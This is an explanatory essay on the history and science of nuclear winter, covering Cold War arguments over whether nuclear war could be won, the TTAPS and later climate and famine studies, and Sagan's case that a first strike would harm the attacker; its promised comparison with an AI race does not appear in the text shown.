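# Nuclear winter research, the recognition that nuclear war could not be won, and the comparison with an AI race

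## What it meant to win a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is a period of cold and darkness, lasting months or years, that would follow if nuclear explosions set cities on fire and the smoke blocked the sun. Scientists worked out the idea in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads. Some of them concluded that a country that attacked first might still ruin itself, even if it suffered no retaliation. In November 1985 the American president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used the same sentence in April 1982, before the main studies appeared, so it is unclear how much the science influenced the agreement. The question matters beyond Cold War history because an argument of the same form might restrain a race between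 states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

At Geneva in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. Around 1980, a number of well-placed people in Washington had thought that such a war could be won and that the Soviet Union was planning to win it.

### Weapons and terms

Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Jimmy Carter, counted more than 6,000 warheads on each side with yields of 50 kilotons to one megaton. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.) Any one of them would kill several hundred thousand people if it exploded over a city. The historian Theodore Draper quoted Brown's figures in a November 1983 lecture at Princeton that The New York Review of Books printed. He also quoted President Mitterrand of France, who said that autumn that each superpower had 8,000 to 9,000 warheads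 on 2,000 to 3,000 launchers. The stockpiles were much larger if battlefield and other shorter-range weapons were included, and the Soviet stockpile passed 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

Land-based missiles, submarines and bombers carried the long-range warheads. Reagan compared the three at a National Security Council meeting in April 1982, and *Reagan's Secret War*, by Anderson and Anderson, reproduces his remarks from the minutes. He said bombers took twelve hours to arrive and submarines were "not so accurate", so the sudden threat came from the land-based missiles.

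A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Retaliation, or a second strike, is the victim's attack with whatever forces survive. Strategists call attacks on military forces counterforce, and attacks on cities and industry countervalue. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

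The reasoning behind that condition dates back to at least September 1945, when the economist Jacob Viner wrote that retaliation in equal terms was unavoidable, which made the bomb "a war deterrent, a peace-making force". Governments kept looking for a more usable strategy. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, adopted a counterforce strategy in 1962 but soon backed away from it. One reason, according to Draper, was a Pentagon study of the 1960s, which estimated that 30 to 150 million Americans and a similar number of Soviet citizens would die even if both sides tried to avoid heavily populated areas.

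### Three meanings of winning

People who argued about victory often had different things in mind.

- **Disarming the enemy.** A first strike destroys so much that the victim has too little left for a serious reply.
- **Ending the war on better terms.** Neither side disarms the other, but one of them keeps enough weapons in reserve, over weeks or months, to force a settlement it likes.
- **Recovering faster.** Both countries suffer terribly, and the one that rebuilds sooner comes out ahead.

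Paul Nitze, an American official who worked on nuclear policy for decades, meant something close to recovery by winning. In a passage that Rhizome quotes, he used "win" to compare the two adversaries' positions after the war, and thought it "quite possible" that one side could win decisively. By that definition, a country could lose most of its cities and still win if its adversary lost more.

### The case that victory was possible

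Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in the magazine *Commentary* in July 1977. He argued that Soviet generals had never accepted that nuclear weapons made war useless as an instrument of policy, and that they bought weapons and built shelters accordingly. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had lost about 20 million people in the Second World War and come out stronger. Allowing for population growth, it could now lose 30 million and be no worse off, in casualties, than in 1945. That October he told a student dinner that most of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the "theory of mutual destruction", according to *U.S. Defense* (Gadecki, 1977), an article in the Harvard student newspaper. He expected the Soviets to be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

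Pipes had also led a secret panel of outside experts, including Nitze, that reviewed American intelligence on Soviet strategy. He later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the panel had found a Soviet "war-fighting strategy" and a build-up to match. By his account, the Carter administration at first rejected this finding, then reached much the same view through its own study, and in 1980 issued Presidential Directive 59, which provided for selective nuclear strikes as well as all-out retaliation.

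Soviet planning to come out of a nuclear war in better shape than the enemy does not necessarily show that the Soviets wanted such a war or expected to be well off after it. P. J. Friel, in a paper that the Nautilus Institute posted online in 2012, took Pipes to be describing a plan for survival and rapid recovery if general war broke out, and not necessarily a plan to start one. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* similarly says that the Soviets wanted some prospect of surviving as a nation and defeating the main enemy, and thought that striving for this would itself help to prevent war.

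The best-known American argument for victory came in the summer of 1980 from Colin Gray and Keith Payne, two analysts at the Hudson Institute. Gray and Payne (1980), in *Victory is Possible*, started from the observation that a nuclear war, unlike Armageddon, could end in many different ways. Officials who assumed that nobody could survive one were making the assumption come true, because they did not prepare to survive. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

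1. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if ordinary forces failed, so it might have to use them first.
2. A president who expected the Soviet reply to destroy his country would not keep that promise, and Moscow knew it.
3. The promise was therefore credible only if the United States had a plan for a nuclear war that it could survive and that achieved something.
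4. Such a plan would hit Soviet nuclear forces and the apparatus through which the Communist Party ruled, while civil defence, air defence and missile defence protected Americans. Gray and Payne thought this could hold American deaths to about 20 million.

The first two steps are hard to dismiss. *The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also considered it very likely that the United States would be the one to escalate, after some disaster in the Persian Gulf or Western Europe. By the early 1960s, Charles de Gaulle had said, more or less, that it would be irrational for the United States to commit suicide for Western Europe. Even Draper, who thought the idea of winning a nuclear war was a dangerous temptation, admitted that nobody had found a good answer to this problem. Gray had made the same point in an earlier article, *Nuclear strategy*, arguing that if deterrence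 failed, a president without a theory of victory could only surrender or fight on with no clear strategy.

The Reagan administration planned for a less ambitious victory than Gray and Payne's, one that meant ending the war on better terms. In March 1982 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, signed a secret five-year Defense Guidance that told the armed forces to prepare for a "protracted" nuclear war. Richard Halloran broke the story in the *New York Times* that May and revisited it in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008). Under the guidance, the United States "must prevail" and force an early end to the fighting on favourable terms. It must also hold weapons in reserve throughout, so that it would never end a nuclear war disarmed while an enemy was still armed.

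A few officials went further. Thomas K. Jones, an engineer in Weinberger's Pentagon, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the United States could recover from a nuclear war in two to four years if people dug holes and covered them with doors and three feet of earth. Halloran notes that most of the Pentagon did not think this way. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. It resembled the defensive half of what Gray and Payne wanted, but Reagan presented it as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

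Weinberger himself said that a defense secretary who was not planning to prevail ought to be impeached, but he also wrote to Draper in 1983 that "there could be no winners in a nuclear war". Draper concluded that the administration had officially adopted the policy while publicly disavowing it. A kinder reading is that Weinberger wanted to convince Soviet leaders they could not win, and thought the way to do so was to prepare for a long war. He would have needed the same weapons under either reading, which is partly why the argument went on so long.

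### The case against

A disarming first strike would have been the clearest form of victory, but it was probably the least plausible. Draper pointed out that it had to be both a surprise and thorough, and that no general could rehearse it. Even if it destroyed every silo on land, submarines at sea would survive. Nor would a counterforce strike, one aimed at military targets, necessarily spare civilians. In *Limited Nuclear War*, Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel used Pentagon and independent calculations to examine Soviet strikes on the United States. They found that strikes that killed relatively few people would achieve nothing of military significance, and that seriously damaging American nuclear forces would kill very large numbers of civilians.

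Draper also cites a 1968 analysis in which more Americans would die if the United States struck first than if the Soviet Union did, because the side that strikes first aims at missiles, while the side that strikes back aims mainly at cities.

Better terms depended on keeping the war under control. Brown, who was defense secretary when Carter issued Directive 59, thought any nuclear exchange with the Soviets had a good chance of escalating out of control. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1982, saw little chance of keeping such a war limited or protracted, and said preparing for a long one could be "a bottomless pit" of spending. Fighting a long war would take a large reserve of secure and accurate weapons, and a command network that still worked after weeks of attack. Nobody had any data on whether a nuclear war could be kept under control. Fred Iklé, who supervised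 the drafting of the Defense Guidance, once remarked during a breakfast discussion of how a nuclear war might go that "none of us really knows what he is talking about".

As for recovery, Brown thought that more than 100 million people could die in each of the United States, the Soviet Union and the European nations within half an hour. The CIA judged that Soviet civil defence could not prevent massive losses in a major attack, which counts against the idea that the Soviet Union could withstand one. Louis René Beres (1983), in *Victory Is Not Possible*, answered the strategists with medical evidence about death, injury and disease, and with the older standard that a war should leave a country with some benefit, which a nuclear war would not. The two camps were partly using different tests of victory. Nitze compared the survivors with the enemy, while Beres asked what the survivors would have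 gained, so by his test even the side that recovered faster would have lost.

### What leaders had already said

Leaders on both sides had concluded without climate science that a nuclear war could not be won. Dwight Eisenhower, accepting renomination at the Republican convention in August 1956, told the delegates that with thermonuclear weapons there could be no victory for anyone. He did not conclude that the United States should never fight. Early in his presidency he had told his National Security Council that if the Soviets tried to overrun Europe, "we should have no recourse but to go to war". History News Network quotes the remark to dispute the view of him as a man of peace.

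The Soviet view seems to have changed with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fyodor Burlatsky worked in the party's Central Committee at the time and knew Nikita Khrushchev. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled many years later that Khrushchev came out of the crisis feeling that no one could use nuclear weapons. Leonid Brezhnev said publicly, at the party congress in early 1981, that to count on winning a nuclear war was "dangerous madness".

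That autumn Reagan said that Soviet leaders, judging by what they said "among themselves", thought a nuclear war winnable. Pipes, who was by then on Reagan's National Security Council staff, had argued the same. *Pravda* asked Brezhnev to respond and printed his answer on 21 October 1981. Brezhnev said that only someone who had decided to commit suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it, and that an attacker would not achieve his ends, however strong he was and whatever method he chose. The same day, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Oleg Troyanovsky, sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as an official document (Troyanovsky 1981, *Carta, de fecha 21 de octubre de 1981, dirigida al Secretario General*). The English text of Brezhnev's answer is in a volume of his speeches on the Marxists Internet Archive.

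Brezhnev had an obvious motive to say this, since he was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces also kept growing while he said it. But some evidence suggests that Soviet military leaders agreed with him. Soviet officers who spoke to American interviewers around the end of the Cold War, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, said that by the early 1970s the military leadership thought victory was unattainable in any meaningful sense. The General Staff had no working definition of victory.

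Brezhnev's reason was that "retribution will inevitably follow." American critics of the war-winning plans gave the same reason. Gray and Payne relied on it too, in a way, since they wanted to destroy Soviet missiles and build defences so that retaliation would be weak enough for the United States to survive. They all assumed that the danger to a country that struck first was retaliation, and they disagreed about whether a government could limit it enough to survive. By the reasoning of 1981, an attacker whose first strike prevented any retaliation would have won, and the smoke from the burning cities would have harmed only the victim.

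## How smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth

If smoke from a burning city rises high enough, winds spread it around the hemisphere, and it blocks sunlight from everyone underneath, including the people of the country that attacked. Scientists have argued since 1982 about how much smoke a nuclear war would send that high, but much less about what the smoke would do there.

### From fireball to harvest

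The US Congress requested a review of the subject in its defence legislation for 2021. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), describes a chain of causes from the explosion to the food supply, in which each step adds to the uncertainty from earlier steps.

A nuclear explosion starts fires in two ways. The fireball gives off light and heat, for about ten seconds if the weapon has a yield of one megaton, and this can ignite wood and cloth kilometres away. The blast wave then puts out some of these fires and starts others by breaking gas lines and equipment. If enough of a dense city catches fire at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with air rushing in from all sides and a column of smoke rising in the middle. According to a 1960s rule of thumb quoted by the National Academies, a firestorm needs about 40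 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at the same time, light winds and an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel minimum was based on Hiroshima, which had an estimated 39 kilograms per square metre. Hamburg had about four times as much fuel per square metre when Allied bombers burned it in 1943.

The amount of smoke is then a matter of multiplication:

> smoke = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per kilogram burned

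TTAPS, the 1983 study in *Science* by Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, assumed that city-centre fires in its main scenario would cover 12,000 square kilometres, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre. It assumed that all of this fuel would burn and that 1.1 per cent of it would become smoke that stayed in the air. That gives 13 or 14 million tonnes of smoke. The suburbs had less fuel per square metre but covered far more ground, and added another 116 million tonnes. Because the four quantities are multiplied together, overestimating each by a factor of two would give sixteen times the true amount of smoke.

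How long the smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather occurs, rain washes smoke out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so particles stay there for years. Ordinary fires leave most of their smoke in the troposphere, but a firestorm may push some of its smoke into the stratosphere. Soot, the black part of the smoke, can also climb further because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and lifts the soot.

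As soot high in the atmosphere thickens, the direct sunlight reaching the ground falls exponentially. At an optical depth (the standard measure of how opaque the air is) of 1, about 37 per cent gets through, at 3 about 5 per cent, and at 5 less than 1 per cent. The first smoke to arrive therefore causes most of the darkening, and doubling an already thick cloud changes little.

The ground normally gains heat from sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation. Soot blocks much of the sunlight but lets most of the infrared escape, so the ground cools. Land cools within weeks because the layer of soil involved stores only about as much heat as one metre of seawater, according to the National Academies. The layer of ocean involved is nearly 70 metres deep and takes about a decade to respond. The interiors of continents would therefore cool more than the coasts. Rainfall would also drop, since a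 colder surface evaporates less water.

Crops are sensitive to much smaller changes than these. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in the winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed to the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. It cooled the world by only about 1 °C on average, yet the following year brought such hard frosts that people in Europe and America called it the year without a summer. Sagan wrote that another 1 °C of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15 °C would end wheat and corn production in the United States even if every farm and tractor survived. After the soot cleared, a damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which harms plants and plankton.

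The 2025 National Academies committee judged that scientists understand the climate part of this chain fairly well but know much less about which weapons would go off where, how the fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Whether a nuclear winter would happen at all depends mainly on the mass of soot and the height it reaches, and both depend on the fires.

### Twilight at noon

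Before 1982, scientists who studied nuclear war and the atmosphere worked mostly on radioactive fallout and the ozone layer. That year the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks wrote an article subtitled "Twilight at Noon" for a special issue of the Swedish journal *Ambio*, and noticed that the fires started by a nuclear war might matter more. They considered one war of 5,750 megatons and another of 10,000, and assumed that forests would burn for two months. According to the National Academies, they estimated that the fires would put 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere, enough to cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of between 2 and 150. They did not estimate the effect on temperature.

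The TTAPS group estimated how much the smoke would cool the Earth. Its members had worked on dust in planetary atmospheres, including that of Mars, and already had computer models of how fine particles heat the air and shade the ground. They took the idea of smoke from Crutzen and Birks and added burning cities, which produce blacker smoke than forests do. Almost 100 scientists discussed the results at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The group announced the results in Washington on 31 October, and *Science* published the paper in December. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter".

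TTAPS worked through several dozen possible wars. Sagan presented five of them in *Foreign Affairs*:

| Case | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry | What blocks the light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline war | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Smoke and dust |
| Attack on silos | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | Dust only |
| Attack on cities | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Smoke only |
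| Severe attack on silos | 5,000 | 700 | 0% | Dust only |
| Severe full war | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Smoke and dust |

("Severe" means that the authors chose pessimistic but still plausible values for the things they did not know.)

In the baseline war scenario, fires put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. Average temperatures inland in the Northern Hemisphere fell by around 35 °C within a month, to about −23 °C. Daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and took a year or more to recover fully. In the severe full-scale war scenario, daylight fell to about 0.1 per cent of normal, too dark for any plant to photosynthesise.

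The 3,000-megaton case was a counterforce attack, on missile silos and other military targets, in which Sagan said "not a blade of grass is burned". To destroy a hardened silo, a warhead has to explode at or near the ground, and each megaton threw 25,000 tonnes of very fine dust into the upper atmosphere. TTAPS found that this dust alone caused a cooling of about 10 °C. This case has held up less well than the others because its warheads had yields of 1 to 10 megatons. A war today would involve weapons of a megaton or less, and the National Academies expect these to send much less dust and gas directly into the stratosphere. Sagan did not think an attack on silos without fires was realistic, since many military targets are close to cities or forests.

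He called the 100-megaton case perhaps the most striking and unexpected result. In this scenario, 100-kiloton bombs burned the centres of 100 cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, using 0.8 per cent of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, and daylight fell about as far as in the baseline war. A good part of this unexpected effect came from smokier fires, since 3.3 per cent of the burned material became high-altitude smoke, compared with 1.1 per cent for city centres in the baseline war.

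Sagan inferred from such cases a very rough threshold, about 100 million tonnes of smoke released all at once, above which the climatic effects would quickly become severe. A few hundred explosions over cities might produce that much smoke, and 2,000 to 3,000 large ground bursts at silos might raise a comparable amount of dust. He put the threshold at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

### A single column of air

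The one-dimensional TTAPS climate model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, in which smoke could move up and down but not sideways. A column over land had no ocean beside it, so the model left out the winds that would keep bringing warmth from the sea to the continents. It also could not show seasons properly, or gaps in the smoke, or what happens when storms carry smoke into a rainy region.

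Sagan discussed most of this in his article. Preliminary estimates suggested that winds would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, so a drop of 40 °C would become 30 °C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". A safety margin is reasonable when thinking about a danger but less suitable when reporting a prediction, and it gave critics an easy target.

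Some of the simplifications made the result milder. In the model, rain removed smoke from the whole depth of the troposphere, although its upper part can be very dry. The model also left out how hot smoke above cold ground stabilises the air, as a layer of warm air does over a smoggy city. This suppresses vertical mixing and rain, so the smoke lasts longer. Nobody could tell from a one-dimensional model which set of errors was larger.

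### Livermore and Moscow

Two other groups did similar work in 1983. One was at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, described the laboratory's internal report of August 1983 in an article that the blogger ohomen171 (2024) reposted. The Livermore scientists found that smoke from a war with about 6,300 warheads would cut sunlight by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 °C. They had no obvious reason to want this result, but a longer version of the TTAPS paper had been circulating privately for some months by then, so their work was more a check than an independent discovery.

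The other group, Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, simulated the aftermath in three dimensions, with winds and an ocean. Their model was crude even for its time, with only two atmospheric layers, grid boxes of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, and sunlight fixed at its yearly average. It still produced drastic cooling over the continents, in places by tens of degrees. They assumed a smoke load of the size that the Western papers proposed, so they could test whether that much smoke would cool a world with winds and oceans, but not whether a war would produce it.

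### Objections and replies

Edward Teller, a co-founder of Livermore and one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, had written in 1947 that an atomic war might endanger the survival of man. Sagan put the passage at the start of his article and listed Teller among those he thanked for discussions or comments. Teller was not persuaded, and argued in *Nature* in 1984 that the air holds so much water that rain might remove most of the smoke early on, and that scientists should not use such a speculative theory to call for political action. The usual answer was that smoke dries the surrounding air by heating it. This applies better to smoke that has already risen than to smoke still inside the plume, where moist air is rising and its water vapor is condensing. The 2025 committee still listed removal by rain as a major unknown.

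S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, argued in the same journal that year that the smoke would be patchy and short-lived, and that it might even warm the ground by trapping heat. The patchiness was a fair objection to a one-dimensional model. The warming argument was weaker, because soot particles are much smaller than the wavelength of infrared radiation and so absorb far less of it than of visible light.

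Two large reviews followed. The US National Research Council (1985) estimated that a baseline war of 6,500 megatons would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke and cause 10 to 20 °C of cooling. Its smoke estimates ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes across scenarios. An international assessment published in 1986 reached similar temperatures. One of its chapters, *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, warned that the smoke figures came mainly from burning small amounts of material in laboratories, and that it was unclear whether they applied to a burning city.

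The most damaging criticism came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, who had taken the idea seriously from the start. Their three-dimensional model included seasons, ocean heat and smoke that rain could wash out. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported that a summer war would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by roughly 10 °C, for weeks rather than months, and that a winter war would cool it much less. They wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the first studies now had a very low probability, and they also saw no sharp threshold. People began to speak of "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still expected that hunger could kill more people than the explosions, because a 10 °C drop in July would ruin the harvest.

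TTAPS revised its estimates in *Science* in 1990, using three-dimensional simulations done since its earlier work. The five authors now estimated that a war in spring or summer would cool northern mid-latitude land by an average of 10 to 20 °C, with larger drops in some places. They presented this as confirmation of the basic physics, which it was, but the new estimate was also lower than their earlier figure of 35 °C.

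A partial test came in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disturb the climate as far away as South Asia. The smoke turned day into night near the fires and cooled the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the wider effect did not occur, as Sagan later acknowledged. The fires showed that a huge quantity of black smoke is not enough to disturb the climate that widely, but they could not show what a burning city would do, because the wells burned as hundreds of separate fires rather than as a firestorm.

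### Smaller wars

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, found a gap in the literature from 1994 to 2006. In 2007 a group including Turco and Toon from TTAPS, Stenchikov from the Soviet simulation and Alan Robock of Rutgers University studied the effects of a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, each burning 13 square kilometres of city. The total yield was 1.5 megatons, or 0.03 per cent of the TTAPS baseline.

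They estimated that such a war would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. In their climate model it cooled the world by 1.25 °C and cut rainfall by about a tenth. The cooling lasted roughly ten years, which was a new finding. In modern models the sun heats the soot and lifts it well up into the stratosphere, where it stays longer than in any of the TTAPS calculations. When researchers simulated a full American–Russian war in such a model, global temperatures fell by 7 to 8 °C for several years and were still 4 °C below normal after a decade. These figures look smaller than the 1980s figures for continents because they are averages over land and sea. Bardeen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that 150 million tonnes of soot would also destroy up to 75 per cent of the world's ozone.

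In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot would rise. They used the same India–Pakistan war scenario and climate model as an earlier study by Michael Mills and colleagues, who had found a maximum cooling of 1.6 °C. The Los Alamos team found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and found no nuclear winter in any of its simulations. It did so despite assuming that all the carbon in the burning fuel turned into soot, which greatly exaggerates the amount.

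Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos team had based its fuel on a generic American suburb, and that a dense South Asian city would burn quite differently. In 2020, a Livermore study led by Benjamin Wagman addressed the dispute by simulating fires with different amounts of fuel. With 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot rose high and cooled the climate, although it came down sooner than Mills had found. With 10 kilograms, close to the Los Alamos figure, the soot stayed low, rain removed it quickly, and there was no global effect.

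The two sides disagree about the fires, but hardly at all about how the climate would respond to the soot. The Los Alamos team also ran a simulation in which it placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the stratosphere, and found a cooling of 2 °C, at least as much as its opponents had.

Existing measurements give some support both to studies that predict severe cooling and to their critics. The National Academies cite surveys in which American cities averaged 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, below the old minimum for a firestorm. Homes in Kanpur, in northern India, held about 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. Tall buildings can hold more fuel per square metre of ground because they have several floors, but rubble from concrete buildings can bury fuel and keep it from burning. Studies that predict severe cooling have often assumed a firestorm after every explosion, which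 the National Academies committee thought unlikely. Toon and colleagues also assumed 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel in 2019, whereas measurements average nearer 8 grams for burning structures and about half a gram for forest fires. Burning oil can produce 50 grams, so an attack on refineries could produce more soot per kilogram of fuel than they assumed.

Most of these points suggest less soot than the severe predictions require. But nearly all recent studies have counted only black soot and ignored the organic particles that make up much of real smoke. When Wagman's team added 15 million tonnes of organic particles to 5 million tonnes of soot, the loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about 75 per cent.

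Bushfires in Australia put about one million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere in early 2020. Satellites tracked isolated bubbles of it rising to 35 kilometres, which confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke, but most of it stopped at about 22 kilometres. According to the National Academies, the particles were probably only about 2.5 per cent soot. Smoke from a burning city might contain much more soot and rise higher, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

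### Famine

Researchers estimate deaths from the cooling by feeding a climate model's output into models of crops, fisheries and trade. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues did this in 2020 for the 5-million-tonne case. In their simulations, world production of maize fell by 13 per cent and of wheat by 11 per cent over five years, and the worst single-year loss across the main crops was about four times the largest on record.

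In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues studied a wider range of wars. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In their simulation of the second war, the calories available from farming and fishing fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Most of those deaths would be from hunger in countries that took no part in the war.

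These are the figures people quote most often, and they depend on the longest chain of assumptions. Xia's team took the amount of soot, up to 150 million tonnes, as given, so any error in the fire estimates carries through to the estimated deaths. The team also assumed that international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. People would surely try to adapt, but without much of the world's fuel, fertiliser and shipping, and the crop models do not include those losses. So it is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low for a given amount of soot. It seems safer to accept the broader finding that a loss of food far smaller than 90 per cent would already be a disaster for countries that import much of what they eat.

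### What is agreed now

The 2025 committee did no modelling of its own and reached no conclusion about how much the Earth would cool. It complained that many earlier studies had looked at wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer match the world's stockpiles, and proposed four scenarios for future work, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It mainly asked different research groups to run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have done for decades, so that they could find out why their results disagreed. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article on the report in *Arms Control Today*, described scientists as divided.

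The United Nations has also started a study, its first on this scale since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024, and the Secretary-General then appointed a panel of 21 scientists (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reports that speakers at the June 2026 workshop said the larger soot scenarios still produce severe cooling, in some cases deeper than in the last ice age, along with failed harvests and damaged fisheries. Pugwash is an organisation of scientists that campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its summary matches the published modelling.

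It is now fairly well settled that soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface, and that more soot would cool it more, up to a point. If a war put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere, the most complete climate models consistently give a maximum cooling of about 1.4 °C, give or take 0.2. That is somewhat more than the cooling after the Tambora eruption, and it would last for years. Estimates of how long the soot would stay up range from two years to eight. It is still an open question whether a given war would produce 5 million tonnes of soot, 150 million, or too little to matter.

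It would make little difference whose cities burned. According to the National Academies, strong winds at high altitude would spread the soot east and west around the Northern Hemisphere within several months, and the soot would cover both hemispheres almost evenly within two or three years. The United States and the Soviet Union lay in the same northern latitudes, where the land cools most in the models.

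## Why a first strike could destroy the country that launched it

If smoke from one superpower's burning cities would cool the other, a country could ruin itself by attacking first, even if nobody fired back. Sagan made this argument in his *Foreign Affairs* article. He then considered how an attacker might avoid this, and ended by arguing for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent.

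By 1983 both superpowers had put several warheads on many of their missiles and made them more accurate, so one missile could in principle destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. That gave an advantage to whoever fired first, and each side feared that the other would. Sagan thought this fear was a major cause of the arms race.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Sagan's reasoning goes like this:

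1. To disarm its enemy, a country would have to hit nearly every missile silo, bomber base, submarine port and command post on land, which would take thousands of warheads.
2. The climatic threshold, above which severe cooling sets in, is only about 500 to 2,000 warheads.
3. Winds would carry the smoke and dust to the attacker's own country.
4. A disarming strike would therefore be national suicide, even if the victim did nothing in return.

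Such a strike is self-defeating in a literal sense, because its own physical effects ruin the attacker.

To estimate the number of warheads, Sagan counted targets. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400. Each also had at least several dozen bomber bases and airstrips, along with ports and command posts. An attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of destroying a target would assign two or perhaps three warheads to it. Sagan put the total at between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. He did not show his working, but his figures match about 1,100 targets in the United States and 1,500 in the Soviet Union:

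| Country attacked | Targets | Two warheads per target | Three warheads per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | about 1,100 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| Soviet Union | about 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

Even the smallest of these attacks is above the top of the threshold range, though Sagan more cautiously placed such an attack close to the threshold and "perhaps well over" it.

Sagan considered retaliation separately. Perhaps 10 to 40 per cent of the victim's silos would survive, as would most of its submarines at sea and any bombers already in the air. A victim with 5,000 warheads might cause a climatic catastrophe by firing just 500 of them at cities. Strategists already knew that retaliation was dangerous. Sagan's new point was that even an attacker who escaped it would have perhaps ten days before the cold and dark arrived. The exact delay matters little, because the smoke could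 destroy the attacker's harvest whether it arrived after ten days or thirty.

### Mutual assured destruction and the Doomsday Machine

Mutual assured destruction also makes a first strike suicidal, but only if the victim strikes back. To do that, the victim needs surviving weapons, a way to send orders and a leader willing to give them. An attacker can try to deny the victim any of these. Sagan described an attacker who keeps submarines in reserve and hopes the threat to the victim's remaining cities will make it surrender instead of retaliate.

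That hope is risky but not absurd. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, wrote in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from his books, quotes the passage. Nuclear winter would harm the attacker whatever the president decided. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger", according to *Really Cold War*, Weiner's February 1984 column in the student newspaper.

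Sagan compared the world's arsenals to a Doomsday Machine, a term he took from Kahn. Kahn imagined a device that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy committed some specified provocation. He called a related device, which would respond to a direct nuclear attack, a Homicide Pact Machine. A country would build either device to make its threats believable by leaving itself no choice about carrying them out.

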